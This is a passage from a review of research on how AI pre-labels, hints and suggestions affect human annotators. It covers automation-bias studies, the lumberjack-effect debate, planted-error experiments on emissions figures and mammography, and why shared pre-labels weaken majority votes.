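| Schroeder and colleagues | None; written tags, with or without AI disclosure; highlighted tags | F1 of 0.47 against unaided majority | No independent gold standard | 54 s; 78 to 79 s; 66 s, with an extra question in assisted groups | Not measured; confidence rose |
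| Levy and colleagues | None; list of ten; list plus finished annotations | Correct concept on 83% of lists and in 85% of finished annotations | No significant change with list; fewer added annotations with finished ones | 6 s without list; 3 s with list | Not measured |
| Neuberger and colleagues | None; flow chart; recommendations; both | F1 of about 0.70 for elements and 0.65 for relations | Higher with recommendations | No significant saving over no help | Lower with recommendations |
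| Lin and Mutludogan | By hand; five AI workflows | 68% to 88% of boxes accepted unchanged | F1 of 0.71 to 0.77 with AI; none given by hand | 47.5 s by hand; 4.6 to 23.2 s with AI | Highest by hand, according to interviews |
| Hochheiser and colleagues | None; drug names; names and interactions | 31% of proposed interactions correct | F1 of 0.77; 0.73; 0.56 | Self-reported in broad bands | Easiest with names only |
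| *MarkupLens* | None; half of detections; all detections | Same model throughout | Not scored | No significant difference | 58; 42; 33 |

No measure changes steadily with the degree of assistance across these studies. Workload in *MarkupLens* comes closest, falling twice as assistance increased, but the second fall was not significant. In the study of drug interactions, the middle degree of assistance felt easiest. Adding a flow chart to the recommendations hardly changed workload.

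Annotation time depends more on what annotators have to do with the help than on how much help they get. A list halved the time when the alternative was searching 400,000 concepts, but written tags saved no time when people still had to read the excerpt and answer every question. Accuracy varied with the quality of the suggestions. It rose with Neuberger and colleagues' recommendations, which were better than the participants' unaided work, but not with the weak interaction detector.

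The AI's influence on people's answers also grew unevenly. Most of it appeared with the first written suggestion, and highlighting added a little more. This suggests that hints can sway people too, not just filled-in labels.

None of these experiments shows whether a wrong pre-label does more damage than an equally wrong hint, though research on other kinds of automation suggests it would. Levy and colleagues came closest by weakening both the lists and the finished annotations. But they removed correct concepts from the lists and added false terms to the annotations, so the two forms of help never contained the same errors. A direct test would give one group a wrong answer as a line of text and another group the same answer already filled in, then count how often each group kept it.

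## What does research on other kinds of automation predict?

Researchers who study pilots, drivers and control-room operators have compared degrees of automation directly, which few labelling experiments have done. They have also studied what people do when the automation fails. Their results suggest that more complete assistance makes failures harder to handle, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks, and some of it doesn't apply to labelling.

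### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single scale from manual to automatic can't show. In a hospital, a machine could draw attention to an abnormal heart rate, use it with other symptoms to make a diagnosis, recommend a drug and deliver it through a pump. Or a doctor could accept the machine's diagnosis but choose the treatment alone.

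The levels are easiest to see at the choosing stage. At a low level, the machine lists options. At a higher level, it picks one and goes ahead unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts without asking. The model was not designed for labelling, but the degrees of assistance fit it roughly as follows.

| Assistance | What the AI does | Stages automated |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passage or image region | Directs the annotator's attention | Gathering |
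| Ranked list of labels | Estimates how well each label fits and narrows the options | Gathering and analysing; choosing at a low level |
| Written suggestion | Names one answer | Gathering and analysing; choosing at a higher level |
| Pre-label | Names one answer and fills it in | All four, but the annotator can overrule it |
| Automatic labelling | Produces the final label | All four, at the highest level |

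Analysing and choosing are harder to separate in labelling than in flying. A pilot who knows that an engine is overheating still has to decide whether to shut it down, but an annotator has almost nothing left to decide after recognising an object as a truck. The two stages are easier to separate when annotators have to apply a rule. For example, an AI might point out that a person in the quarry is half hidden behind a truck and leave the annotator to decide whether the guidelines require a box.

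### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They attribute the drop to a loss of situation awareness, or knowing what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next.

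The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each with at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed (Kendall's tau). A value of 1 means the outcome rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

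| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance on a second task | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 no difference |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 4 not worse |

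The benefit for routine performance is well supported, but the other results are less certain. The correlations show how consistently the effects went in one direction, not how large they were, and small experiments count as much as large ones. For workload, the meta-analysis gives a p-value of about 0.05, but the test statistic it reports (t = −1.28, from 12 experiments) corresponds to about 0.11, so the average fall in workload could easily be due to chance. The results for situation awareness and for breakdowns only just reach significance, in one-tailed tests.

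The best-known finding is that people perform worse after a breakdown if the automation had been helping them to choose what to do, as well as to understand the situation. In six of the experiments, the less automated condition helped only with understanding and the more automated one helped with both. Across these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who choose for themselves stay informed enough to take over.

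That figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the published correlations include performance after a breakdown for only those two. Researchers who worked on the meta-analysis also ran both experiments. They looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, so the boundary is better treated as a hypothesis than an established threshold.

One other experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer then released the weapon. Pilots made smaller tracking errors with either form of automation than without it. They also responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision than when the computer did.

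The breakdown results are also hard to apply to labelling, because in those experiments the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. The equivalent in labelling is an annotator whose pre-labels disappear halfway through a session, not one who accepts a wrong pre-label. The meta-analysis did include cases where people followed wrong advice, but it counted them under situation awareness, together with questionnaires and several other kinds of error. The evidence closest to undercorrection is therefore part of the −0.29 for situation awareness, which comes from mixed results, not the −0.90 for breakdowns.

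### Competition for attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have manual tasks that compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone who has to steer by hand while software monitors the engine will look at the engine gauges less often, which does no harm until the software misses a fault. The same explanation covers automation bias if people who already have a recommendation pay less attention to evidence that might contradict it.

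In a classic 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable.

Later research has tried to explain why constant reliability has this effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer simulation that reproduces both the effect and a known remedy, which is to hand the task back to the person from time to time.

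Driving research also suggests that drivers lose situation awareness when they take up other tasks. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found this with both kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control only manages speed and distance, so the driver still has to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets the driver attend to something else.

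Annotators who check pre-labels often have no second task to distract them, but different parts of the work on a single item can compete for their attention. In the quarry photograph, an annotator may have to check four proposed boxes and also search for cones that the AI missed. Drawing the missing boxes is active work with a visible result, so it could easily take attention away from checking the proposed ones. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per item also have a reason to move on quickly.

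The vigilance research described earlier is less encouraging, since it found that people miss rare signals even when watching for them is their only task. The two findings may be compatible, because failures frequent enough to keep people alert during an experimental session are much easier to catch than one wrong pre-label in every hundred over a working day.

### Does the trade-off exist in realistic work?

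In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, the participants were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off on licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to isolate it. More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the valve. It improved their situation awareness, although the lumberjack effect predicts a decline.

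Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that designers should be cautious about applying predictions based on simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier commentary, they agreed with another researcher that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the study. The main one is that a valve failed while the software that guided crews through the procedures kept working, so a more automated version of the software might well have helped them deal with the valve. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators after each scenario how important various readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and the operators reported more problems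 with being "out of the loop" as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions and added data from two more scenarios. This made the analysis much more sensitive, but they still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), which answers much of the complaint about the small sample. Their defence of the valve is also reasonable, because automation in real plants and aircraft often has problems when a component it depends on fails. A later defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that their scenario was realistic in this respect. Their measure of situation awareness is harder to defend, because knowing afterwards what had been important differs from following events as they happen.

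Findings from nuclear research are also mixed. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and reported less mental workload, but their situation awareness fell, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Because of this dispute, it is unclear how far the trade-off applies to expert work, such as finding side effects in clinical notes. The dispute matters less for simple labelling, because a crowdworker who picks one of 21 categories for a customer's message is more like a student in a laboratory than a nuclear operator. The objection about the valve matters more, because the AI that annotators work with can itself be wrong. The crews in the simulator apparently never had to reject bad advice, so their results can't show whether more automation would have made them accept it.

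### Why more automation may not lower workload

Research on cars, like the meta-analysis, has found mixed results for workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found about the same workload in partly automated driving as in manual driving.

In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) asked 30 healthy adults to direct robots in a simulated kitchen. Participants worked in pairs, and each person had to get the right food and drink onto the table within ten minutes. In the least automated condition, they steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose between two actions by imagining a movement to the left or right. The system tried to detect the imagined movement from their brain activity. With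 shared autonomy, they picked a destination and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they used imagined movements to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

| | Least automation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |
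| NASA-TLX workload | Highest | No significant difference from least automation | Significantly lower than both |

Shared autonomy cut the time people spent giving commands by 43%, but it did not significantly lower their workload. Participants said that giving commands by imagining movements took a lot of effort, and shared autonomy still required these commands for every action. Workload probably fell only when the hardest step became rare.

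Full automation completed slightly fewer tasks than shared autonomy, though the difference was not significant. It relied entirely on imagined movements, which the system identified correctly only 59% of the time in tests (guessing would give 50%). With shared autonomy, people selected objects with the more dependable eye tracker, so the two conditions differed in the reliability of the input as well as the degree of automation. Douglas and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their set-up.

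If the same explanation applies to labelling, pre-drawn boxes will lower workload a lot when drawing is the hard part, but much less when the hard part is deciding whether a machine counts as a truck or a wheel loader, because the annotator still has to make that decision.

### Predictions for labelling

The lumberjack effect and the attentional account make predictions about annotators that researchers could test with planted errors.

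| Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Annotators accept a wrong answer more often when it is filled in than when it is a hint. | Show the same wrong label at the top of a list, as a line of text or as a pre-label. |
| Annotators miss more errors when the AI's reliability is constant. | Compare pre-labels that are always 90% correct with blocks that alternate between 80% and 100%. |
| Annotators miss more errors when they also have manual work to do. | Ask one group only to check boxes, and another to check the same boxes and draw missing ones. |
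| Annotators who start from pre-labels know less about the items. | Hide the photograph after the annotator submits it and ask how many people were in it. |
| Annotators do worse after pre-labels stop than after hints stop. | Remove the help halfway through and compare accuracy on the next items. |

If the boundary hypothesis is right and the important change comes when the AI starts to choose, undercorrection in the first test should rise most between the ranked list and the line of text, and less between the line of text and the pre-label. The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues fits the prediction of a smaller second rise, because a written suggestion produced most of the shift in people's answers and highlighting added little. But the experiment is only weak support because it had no ranked list and no independent gold standard.

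Even if pre-labels do make people miss more errors than hints, they may still produce better labels, because annotators may also keep more of the correct answers. By the formula for final accuracy, pre-labels come out ahead when

r × (o for hints − o for pre-labels) > (1 − r) × (u for pre-labels − u for hints) × c

Here o is the share of the AI's correct answers that annotators reject, and u is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Suppose that o is 10% and u is 20% with hints, that o is 4% and u is 40% with pre-labels, and that annotators always replace a rejected wrong answer with the right one. Pre-labels then give higher final accuracy when the AI is right more than about 77% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, final accuracy is 92.4% with pre-labels and 89% with hints, even though annotators miss twice as many of the AI's errors with pre-labels.

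A labelling project can usually add up gains and losses across the whole dataset in this way, because it has many small errors of similar importance. In flying, a single failure can cause a crash that outweighs years of better routine performance. The total is also less useful for labelling projects in which some errors matter far more than others. For Volvo's autonomous trucks, missing a person is much worse than drawing a loose box around a cone, and an average over all boxes would hide the difference.

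A pilot who has lost track of what the aircraft is doing may have only seconds to catch up, while an annotator can look at a photograph again for as long as necessary. Poor situation awareness should therefore do less harm in labelling than in flying, and any drop in accuracy after pre-labels stop may last only a few items. The difference between labelling and flying will be smaller when annotators label video or work under tight time limits.

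In automation experiments, people often miss the first failure but detect later ones more often, presumably because the first one makes them more careful. Annotators meet wrong pre-labels throughout a project, which should help them in the same way. But in a cockpit or control room, an alarm or a wrong reading tends to reveal a missed failure, whereas a wrong label that an annotator accepts enters the dataset without any such signal. Unless someone reviews the work and reports back, annotators learn only from the errors they have already caught, so those who check least will see the least evidence that they need to check more.

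## Which AI errors do annotators miss, and who misses them?

How many wrong pre-labels annotators accept depends on the kind of mistake the AI made and on who is checking. In the largest experiment on this, by Beck and colleagues, annotators caught most wrong digits but fewer than a third of the errors that broke the task's rules.

### An experiment with planted errors

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 US crowdworkers check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Company reports divide these emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. A typical pre-label was "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of the screen. For example, the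 figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes, not a percentage.

All annotators saw the same ten tables, with the same three first. The researchers varied three features of the task, which gave eight groups. The first three pre-labels were all correct for half of the annotators and all wrong for the other half. Half of the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they clicked "incorrect". Half of the annotators could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results included only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong pre-label.

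A week before the annotation task, 1,230 of the annotators answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation, which the researchers presented as unrelated to the task. The others joined later because too few people returned after the survey.

### Errors that look right

| Pre-label | Annotators who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
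| A figure that broke the task's rules | 31% |
| A correct figure that was hard to verify (BlackBerry) | 21% |

These differences make sense given what an annotator has to do to notice each error. A figure with the wrong digits doesn't appear in the table, so comparing the two is enough. A figure from the wrong cell does appear, so the annotator has to check its row and column. When a figure breaks the rules, the row and column may both match. For example, if a table lists Scope 1 emissions for a company's European offices only, the pre-label would look right to anyone who forgot that the figure has to cover the whole company.

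Annotators made the opposite mistake with the BlackBerry table, where four in five rejected a correct pre-label. They could recognise that it was correct only if they knew that Scope 2 emissions can be calculated in two ways. One uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, and the other uses those of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

Annotators were right less than half the time on each of the two hard cases, which is worse than guessing. Something they saw must have pointed them to the wrong answer.

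The scored set had four kinds of error and four wrong pre-labels, so each rate seems to come from a single table and may not apply to others. The 31% may therefore reflect one awkward report as much as rule-based errors in general. If each kind of error did occur once, annotators accepted about a third of the wrong pre-labels. Their overall accuracy of about 67% would then mean they also rejected about a third of the correct ones, and BlackBerry alone would account for most of those rejections.

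Errors that depend on the rules can also bias a dataset in one direction. Beck and colleagues point out that companies with unclear or misleading reports may benefit, because annotators are less likely to notice when the AI has misread them.

All the errors in this experiment were wrong answers, but an AI can also fail to mark something. In Greinacher and Horn's experiment, missing pre-labels did little harm because people could easily find the names themselves. Missing marks seem to do more harm in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, as the attentional account predicts. A cancer is much harder to spot than a company's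 name in a newspaper article, so a reader who takes a missing mark to mean there is no cancer is more likely to overlook one.

AI errors may also affect some parts of an answer more than others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose a category for each breast image and recommended what to do next. Wrong AI risk estimates made their recommendations less accurate but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their categories. When trainees had chosen the right category, they still changed the recommendation to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. Annotators of clinical notes might similarly identify a side effect correctly but accept the AI's wrong answer about whether the doctor blamed the drug.

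### Four principles from survey research

Survey agencies faced the same problem long before they used AI. For example, a coder assigns a standard code to each person's own description of their job, and a second person may check the code. In "dependent verification", the second person sees the first code. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that such checkers miss at least half of the errors. People who checked lists of homes in the same way added only 81% of the missing homes.

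Having the second person work without seeing the first result avoids the problem, but Lyberg and colleagues note that it costs more, is harder to organise and produces its own errors. Since the first answers came from people, some undercorrection probably comes from seeing any answer first, whether or not an AI produced it.

Beck and colleagues took four principles from this research and applied them to pre-labels.

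| Principle | Expected effect on annotators | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People try to save mental effort. | They accept pre-labels more often when disagreeing takes more work. | Make some enter the right value | Fewer corrections |
| People rely on rules of thumb. | Their first impression of the AI shapes later decisions. | Make the first three pre-labels all correct or all wrong | No clear effect |
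| Liking or familiarity can override reasoning. | Those who like AI accept more of its errors. | Survey attitudes beforehand | People who liked AI missed more errors |
| People expect logic, not randomness. | They assume that there is a good reason behind a pre-label. | None | Not tested |

The bonus tested a separate idea, that money would discourage shortcuts. It made no clear difference to any of the measures.

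### Having to enter the right value

Requiring annotators to type in the right value had a more complicated effect than the paper's abstract suggests. These annotators made fewer corrections overall, accepting more wrong pre-labels but also rejecting fewer correct ones. In a simple comparison, they were slightly more accurate than annotators without the requirement (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). In a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent, the requirement reduced corrections and overcorrection but did not change accuracy.

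The abstract mentions only that annotators corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues' April 2026 version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* has a new abstract with the same emphasis. A reader of either abstract would reasonably conclude that the requirement made the labels worse, but neither analysis found that it did.

*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis by Beck (2025), includes an earlier version of the study that gives the regression coefficients. At the error rates in this experiment, they correspond to about 5 percentage points less overcorrection and about 2 points more undercorrection. Only the fall in overcorrection was significant. Strictly, the coefficients apply to annotators who had no chance of a bonus and started with three correct pre-labels.

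This trade-off would be more favourable with a better AI. Only 43% of the pre-labels in the scored tables were correct, so annotators had few correct ones to wrongly change. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the two rates shifted by the same amounts, accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2, or about 4 points. This estimate is optimistic because much of the overcorrection came from one confusing table.

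It is also unclear why annotators made fewer corrections when they had to enter a better figure themselves. They may have accepted doubtful figures to avoid the typing, as the principle of saving effort predicts. Some may also have looked for a better figure and withdrawn a mistaken objection when they couldn't find one. Beck reports that annotators spent more time when they had to enter corrections, but they could have spent it searching or just typing. Saving effort would explain why they accepted more errors, while a more careful search would explain why they rejected fewer correct figures.

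### Attitudes to AI

Annotators with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Based on the coefficients in Beck's thesis, annotators at or above the median on the attitude scale accepted about 7 percentage points more of the wrong pre-labels than those below it, and rejected about 3 points fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was about 3 points lower.

The annotators who had not taken the survey behaved much like those who liked AI. A project that recruits crowdworkers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get people who are, on average, less likely than sceptics to catch errors.

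The coefficients in the thesis don't support Beck and colleagues' claim that attitudes are the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics. The odds of accepting a wrong pre-label were 1.4 times as high for people with favourable attitudes as for the others, 1.7 to 1.9 times as high for the fastest quarter of annotators as for the rest, and 2.1 times as high for Black annotators as for Asian American ones. The researchers treat demographics as stand-ins for characteristics they did not measure, so the last figure does not explain anything by itself. The later paper divides the attitude scale into quarters instead of halves, which may produce a larger contrast between its two ends.

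The sceptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the 7-point and 3-point differences stayed the same, people who liked AI would make more correct decisions when

r × 3 > (1 − r) × 7

where r is the AI's reliability, as before. This is true when the AI is right more than 70% of the time. At 90% reliability, AI enthusiasts would be about 2 points more accurate than sceptics, although they would still miss more errors. A project that recruited only sceptics would therefore catch more errors but could still end up with a worse dataset.

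The experiment also doesn't show that liking AI causes people to miss errors, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. People who tend to agree with whatever they read might both rate AI favourably in a survey and click "correct" more often. Scepticism can also come from experience. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, mentions a senior radiologist's remark that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software. Someone who has learned how such software fails may catch more errors because of that knowledge rather than a negative attitude.

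### Saved effort, misplaced trust or lack of knowledge?

An annotator might accept a wrong figure because checking it was too much work, because they trusted the AI, or because they checked it and didn't know it was wrong. The experiment provides some evidence on each of these reasons but can't fully separate them.

Annotators' speed is the best evidence that some of them accept wrong pre-labels to save effort. The fastest quarter accepted wrong pre-labels roughly 14 percentage points more often than the others, and their accuracy was about 6 points lower. The three slower quarters differed little from each other in accuracy, so taking more time helped only up to a point. This may be why Beck and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between time and accuracy.

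The bonus may have failed to make annotators work harder because it was tiny, so its failure is only weak evidence against the explanation that they were saving effort. An annotator with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence. The ten tables took about nine minutes, so at the basic rate of pay, 7.5 pence was worth about 20 seconds of work, or two seconds per table.

The attitude survey supports misplaced trust as an explanation for missed errors, but the BlackBerry table counts against it as a general explanation. Annotators who deferred to the AI would have accepted its correct figure, but four in five annotators rejected it. Starting with three wrong pre-labels did not make annotators more suspicious. That result is hard to interpret because they could learn only from errors they noticed, and some may already have had firm opinions about AI.

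Lack of knowledge fits the largest difference in the data. Annotators were 51 points more likely to catch wrong digits than a figure that broke the rules. The gap between slow and fast annotators was about 14 points, and the gap between those with different attitudes was 7. Lack of knowledge also explains why people went wrong in both directions on the hard tables. Annotators spent almost as long on wrong pre-labels (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so most of them may not have noticed anything unusual.

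However, applying a rule also takes effort, and annotators who trusted the AI may not have read the rules carefully. The experiment's main weakness here is that it had no group without AI suggestions. If 69% of annotators reading the tables themselves had picked the same rule-breaking figure, the AI would not have caused the error. A rate of only 30% in that group would have meant that the pre-label misled many of the annotators who saw it.

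### Expertise

If annotators miss AI errors mainly because they lack knowledge, experts should miss fewer. The mammography experiment mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared radiologists with three levels of experience. The radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard system for describing breast images that helps doctors decide on the next step. The group sizes below are from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.

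| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misrated more than half of the images for which the AI suggested a wrong rating. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow the AI when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

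In the main part of the experiment, the AI was right on 28 of 40 images, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced group would have reached 71%, about the same as the AI alone.

The gap between the two columns is only a rough measure of the AI's influence, because every image came with a suggestion and there is no record of how the same radiologists would have rated the images alone. Correct suggestions also raise accuracy, which probably explains part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers the comparison between experience levels strong but warns against applying the percentages directly to clinics, partly because the radiologists were not using a real tool.

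A smaller study of brain scans did include unaided readings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the true effect on very experienced readers may not be zero, but the pattern agrees with the mammography results.

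Experts may also be better at labelling live video, where an annotator can't pause to look again. In *Man and the Machine*, Radeta, Freitas and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people, some of them experts in marine life, to label sea animals in video clips as they played, and compared their labels with and without AI help. On test clips, the AI was right about 71% of the time on average. It did best on seabirds (89%) and sea turtles (88%) and worst on dolphins (49%).

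Non-experts benefited most from AI assistance, which brought them close to the experts' level. Experts had less to gain because they matched or outperformed the AI on their own. The AI helped most when an animal was visible only briefly or in part. The hardest part of the task was marking exactly when an animal appeared and disappeared, and AI assistance could lead people to keep labelling an animal after it had gone. But models trained on a combination of expert and AI labels performed best, which Radeta and colleagues attribute to more consistent start and end times. The AI seems to have improved timing in some cases and worsened it in others.

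The non-experts could have approached the experts' level by following an AI that was usually better than they were, without learning to recognise its mistakes. Dolphins would be a useful test, because the AI was wrong about them half the time. If AI assistance lowered non-experts' accuracy on dolphins but not experts', the non-experts would have gained accuracy on other animals while accepting the AI's errors on dolphins.

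Experts can also reject correct pre-labels. In Hochheiser and colleagues' study of drug interactions, the drug expert left out more of the AI's correct findings than the students did.

### How annotators decide which AI to follow

In most labelling projects, annotators work with whatever AI the project provides. Tse (2024) let annotators choose between several AIs in *An Investigation of Human Annotators' AI Teammate Selection and Compliance Behaviours*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo. Participants considered each AI's recent and overall accuracy and how often they had followed its suggestions before. Choosing by accuracy is sensible, but how often someone has followed an AI is a poor guide, because they may have followed it when it was wrong.

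Participants decided whether to accept a suggestion partly by whether it matched the answer they already favoured. If annotators commonly do this, the hardest errors for them to catch will be those they would have made themselves, because an AI suggestion of the same wrong figure looks like confirmation. Participants were also influenced by whether a suggestion offered them a new perspective, so a persuasive wrong answer that offers one can also mislead them.

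Most participants made up stories, based on little evidence, to explain why the AIs behaved differently. This resembles the fourth principle, that people expect logic instead of randomness. Beck and colleagues could not test that principle. An annotator who decides after a few items that an AI is "good with numbers but bad with dates" might check dates carefully and let wrong numbers through. The thesis was exploratory, so its list of influences is better read as ideas to test than as a measure of how strong each influence is.

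### When is accepting without checking reasonable?

Accepting an error is not always a sign of bad judgement. Checking takes time, and if errors are rare or cheap enough, the time is worth more than the corrections. Let k be the cost of checking one item and L the cost of one wrong label in the finished dataset. With o and u again standing for the overcorrection and undercorrection rates, and c for the chance that a replacement label is right, checking pays if

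L × [(1 − r) × (1 − u) × c − r × o] > k

The part in square brackets is the share of labels that annotators fix minus the share they spoil. The table shows how often the AI must be wrong before checking is worthwhile, assuming that checking costs 5 cents per item and annotators fix 60% of the AI's errors.

| Cost of a wrong label | If annotators spoil no correct labels | If they spoil 1% of correct labels |
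|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 42% | 43% |
| $1 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| $10 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

If annotators spoil 1% of the correct labels, checking adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate is below about 1.6%. Checking is then never worthwhile, however serious errors are, provided the added errors are as serious as the removed ones. For the quarry photograph, a project would want annotators to check for missed people even if they sometimes marked someone who wasn't there.

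It can also be reasonable for annotators to leave a pre-label alone when they know too little to judge it. On the two hardest emissions tables, annotators accepted 21% of correct figures and caught 31% of wrong ones. If an AI were right on 80% of such tables and annotators behaved the same way, only 23% of their decisions would be right, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. This shows how much harm an uninformed check can do, though two unusual tables can't establish a general rule.

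Someone who accepts a wrong pre-label has over-relied on the AI for that item under the definition used so far, even if accepting every pre-label was the best policy overall. In the emissions experiment, that would have been a poor policy, because more than half of the scored pre-labels were wrong and most people could easily have caught the wrong digits.

Annotators can make this calculation only if they have some idea of how reliable the AI is. A crowdworker who earns about 20 pence per table, as in this experiment, also loses earnings with each extra minute of checking, while a wrong label usually affects whoever uses the dataset instead. Accepting a doubtful figure can therefore be reasonable for the annotator even when the project's organisers would have paid for the extra minute.

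## Can agreement between assisted annotators be trusted?

Many projects give each item to several annotators to guard against individual mistakes. They treat high agreement as a sign of good labels and keep the majority's answer. Both practices depend on annotators making different mistakes, but people who start from the same pre-label tend to make the same ones.

### Why majority votes work, and when they fail

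The case for majority votes goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose every voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes/no question, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy then rises towards 100%. Agreement is informative for a similar reason, since two people who are usually right will rarely make the same mistake by chance.

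Annotators who work separately can still make correlated errors, because a shared pre-label can influence them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still go wrong together if something else, such as a misleading witness, influences all of them. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* argues that jurors often respond to shared evidence and not directly to the defendant's guilt. A larger jury can judge that evidence more reliably, but it can't make misleading evidence accurate.

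Suppose annotators check 100 yes/no pre-labels, of which 20 are wrong. Each annotator independently misses 40% of the wrong ones and rejects none of the correct ones, so each labels 80 + 12 = 92 items correctly. Two annotators agree on all 80 correct pre-labels. On the wrong ones, they agree when both catch the error (0.6 × 0.6) or both miss it (0.4 × 0.4), which adds 10.4 items. At least two of three annotators catch 64.8% of the errors, so a majority of three is right on 93 items. The table compares these annotators with equally accurate ones whose errors fall independently across all 100 items.

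| | Shared pre-labels | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 90.4% | 85.3% |
| Cohen's kappa, if yes and no are equally common | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 93.0% | 98.2% |
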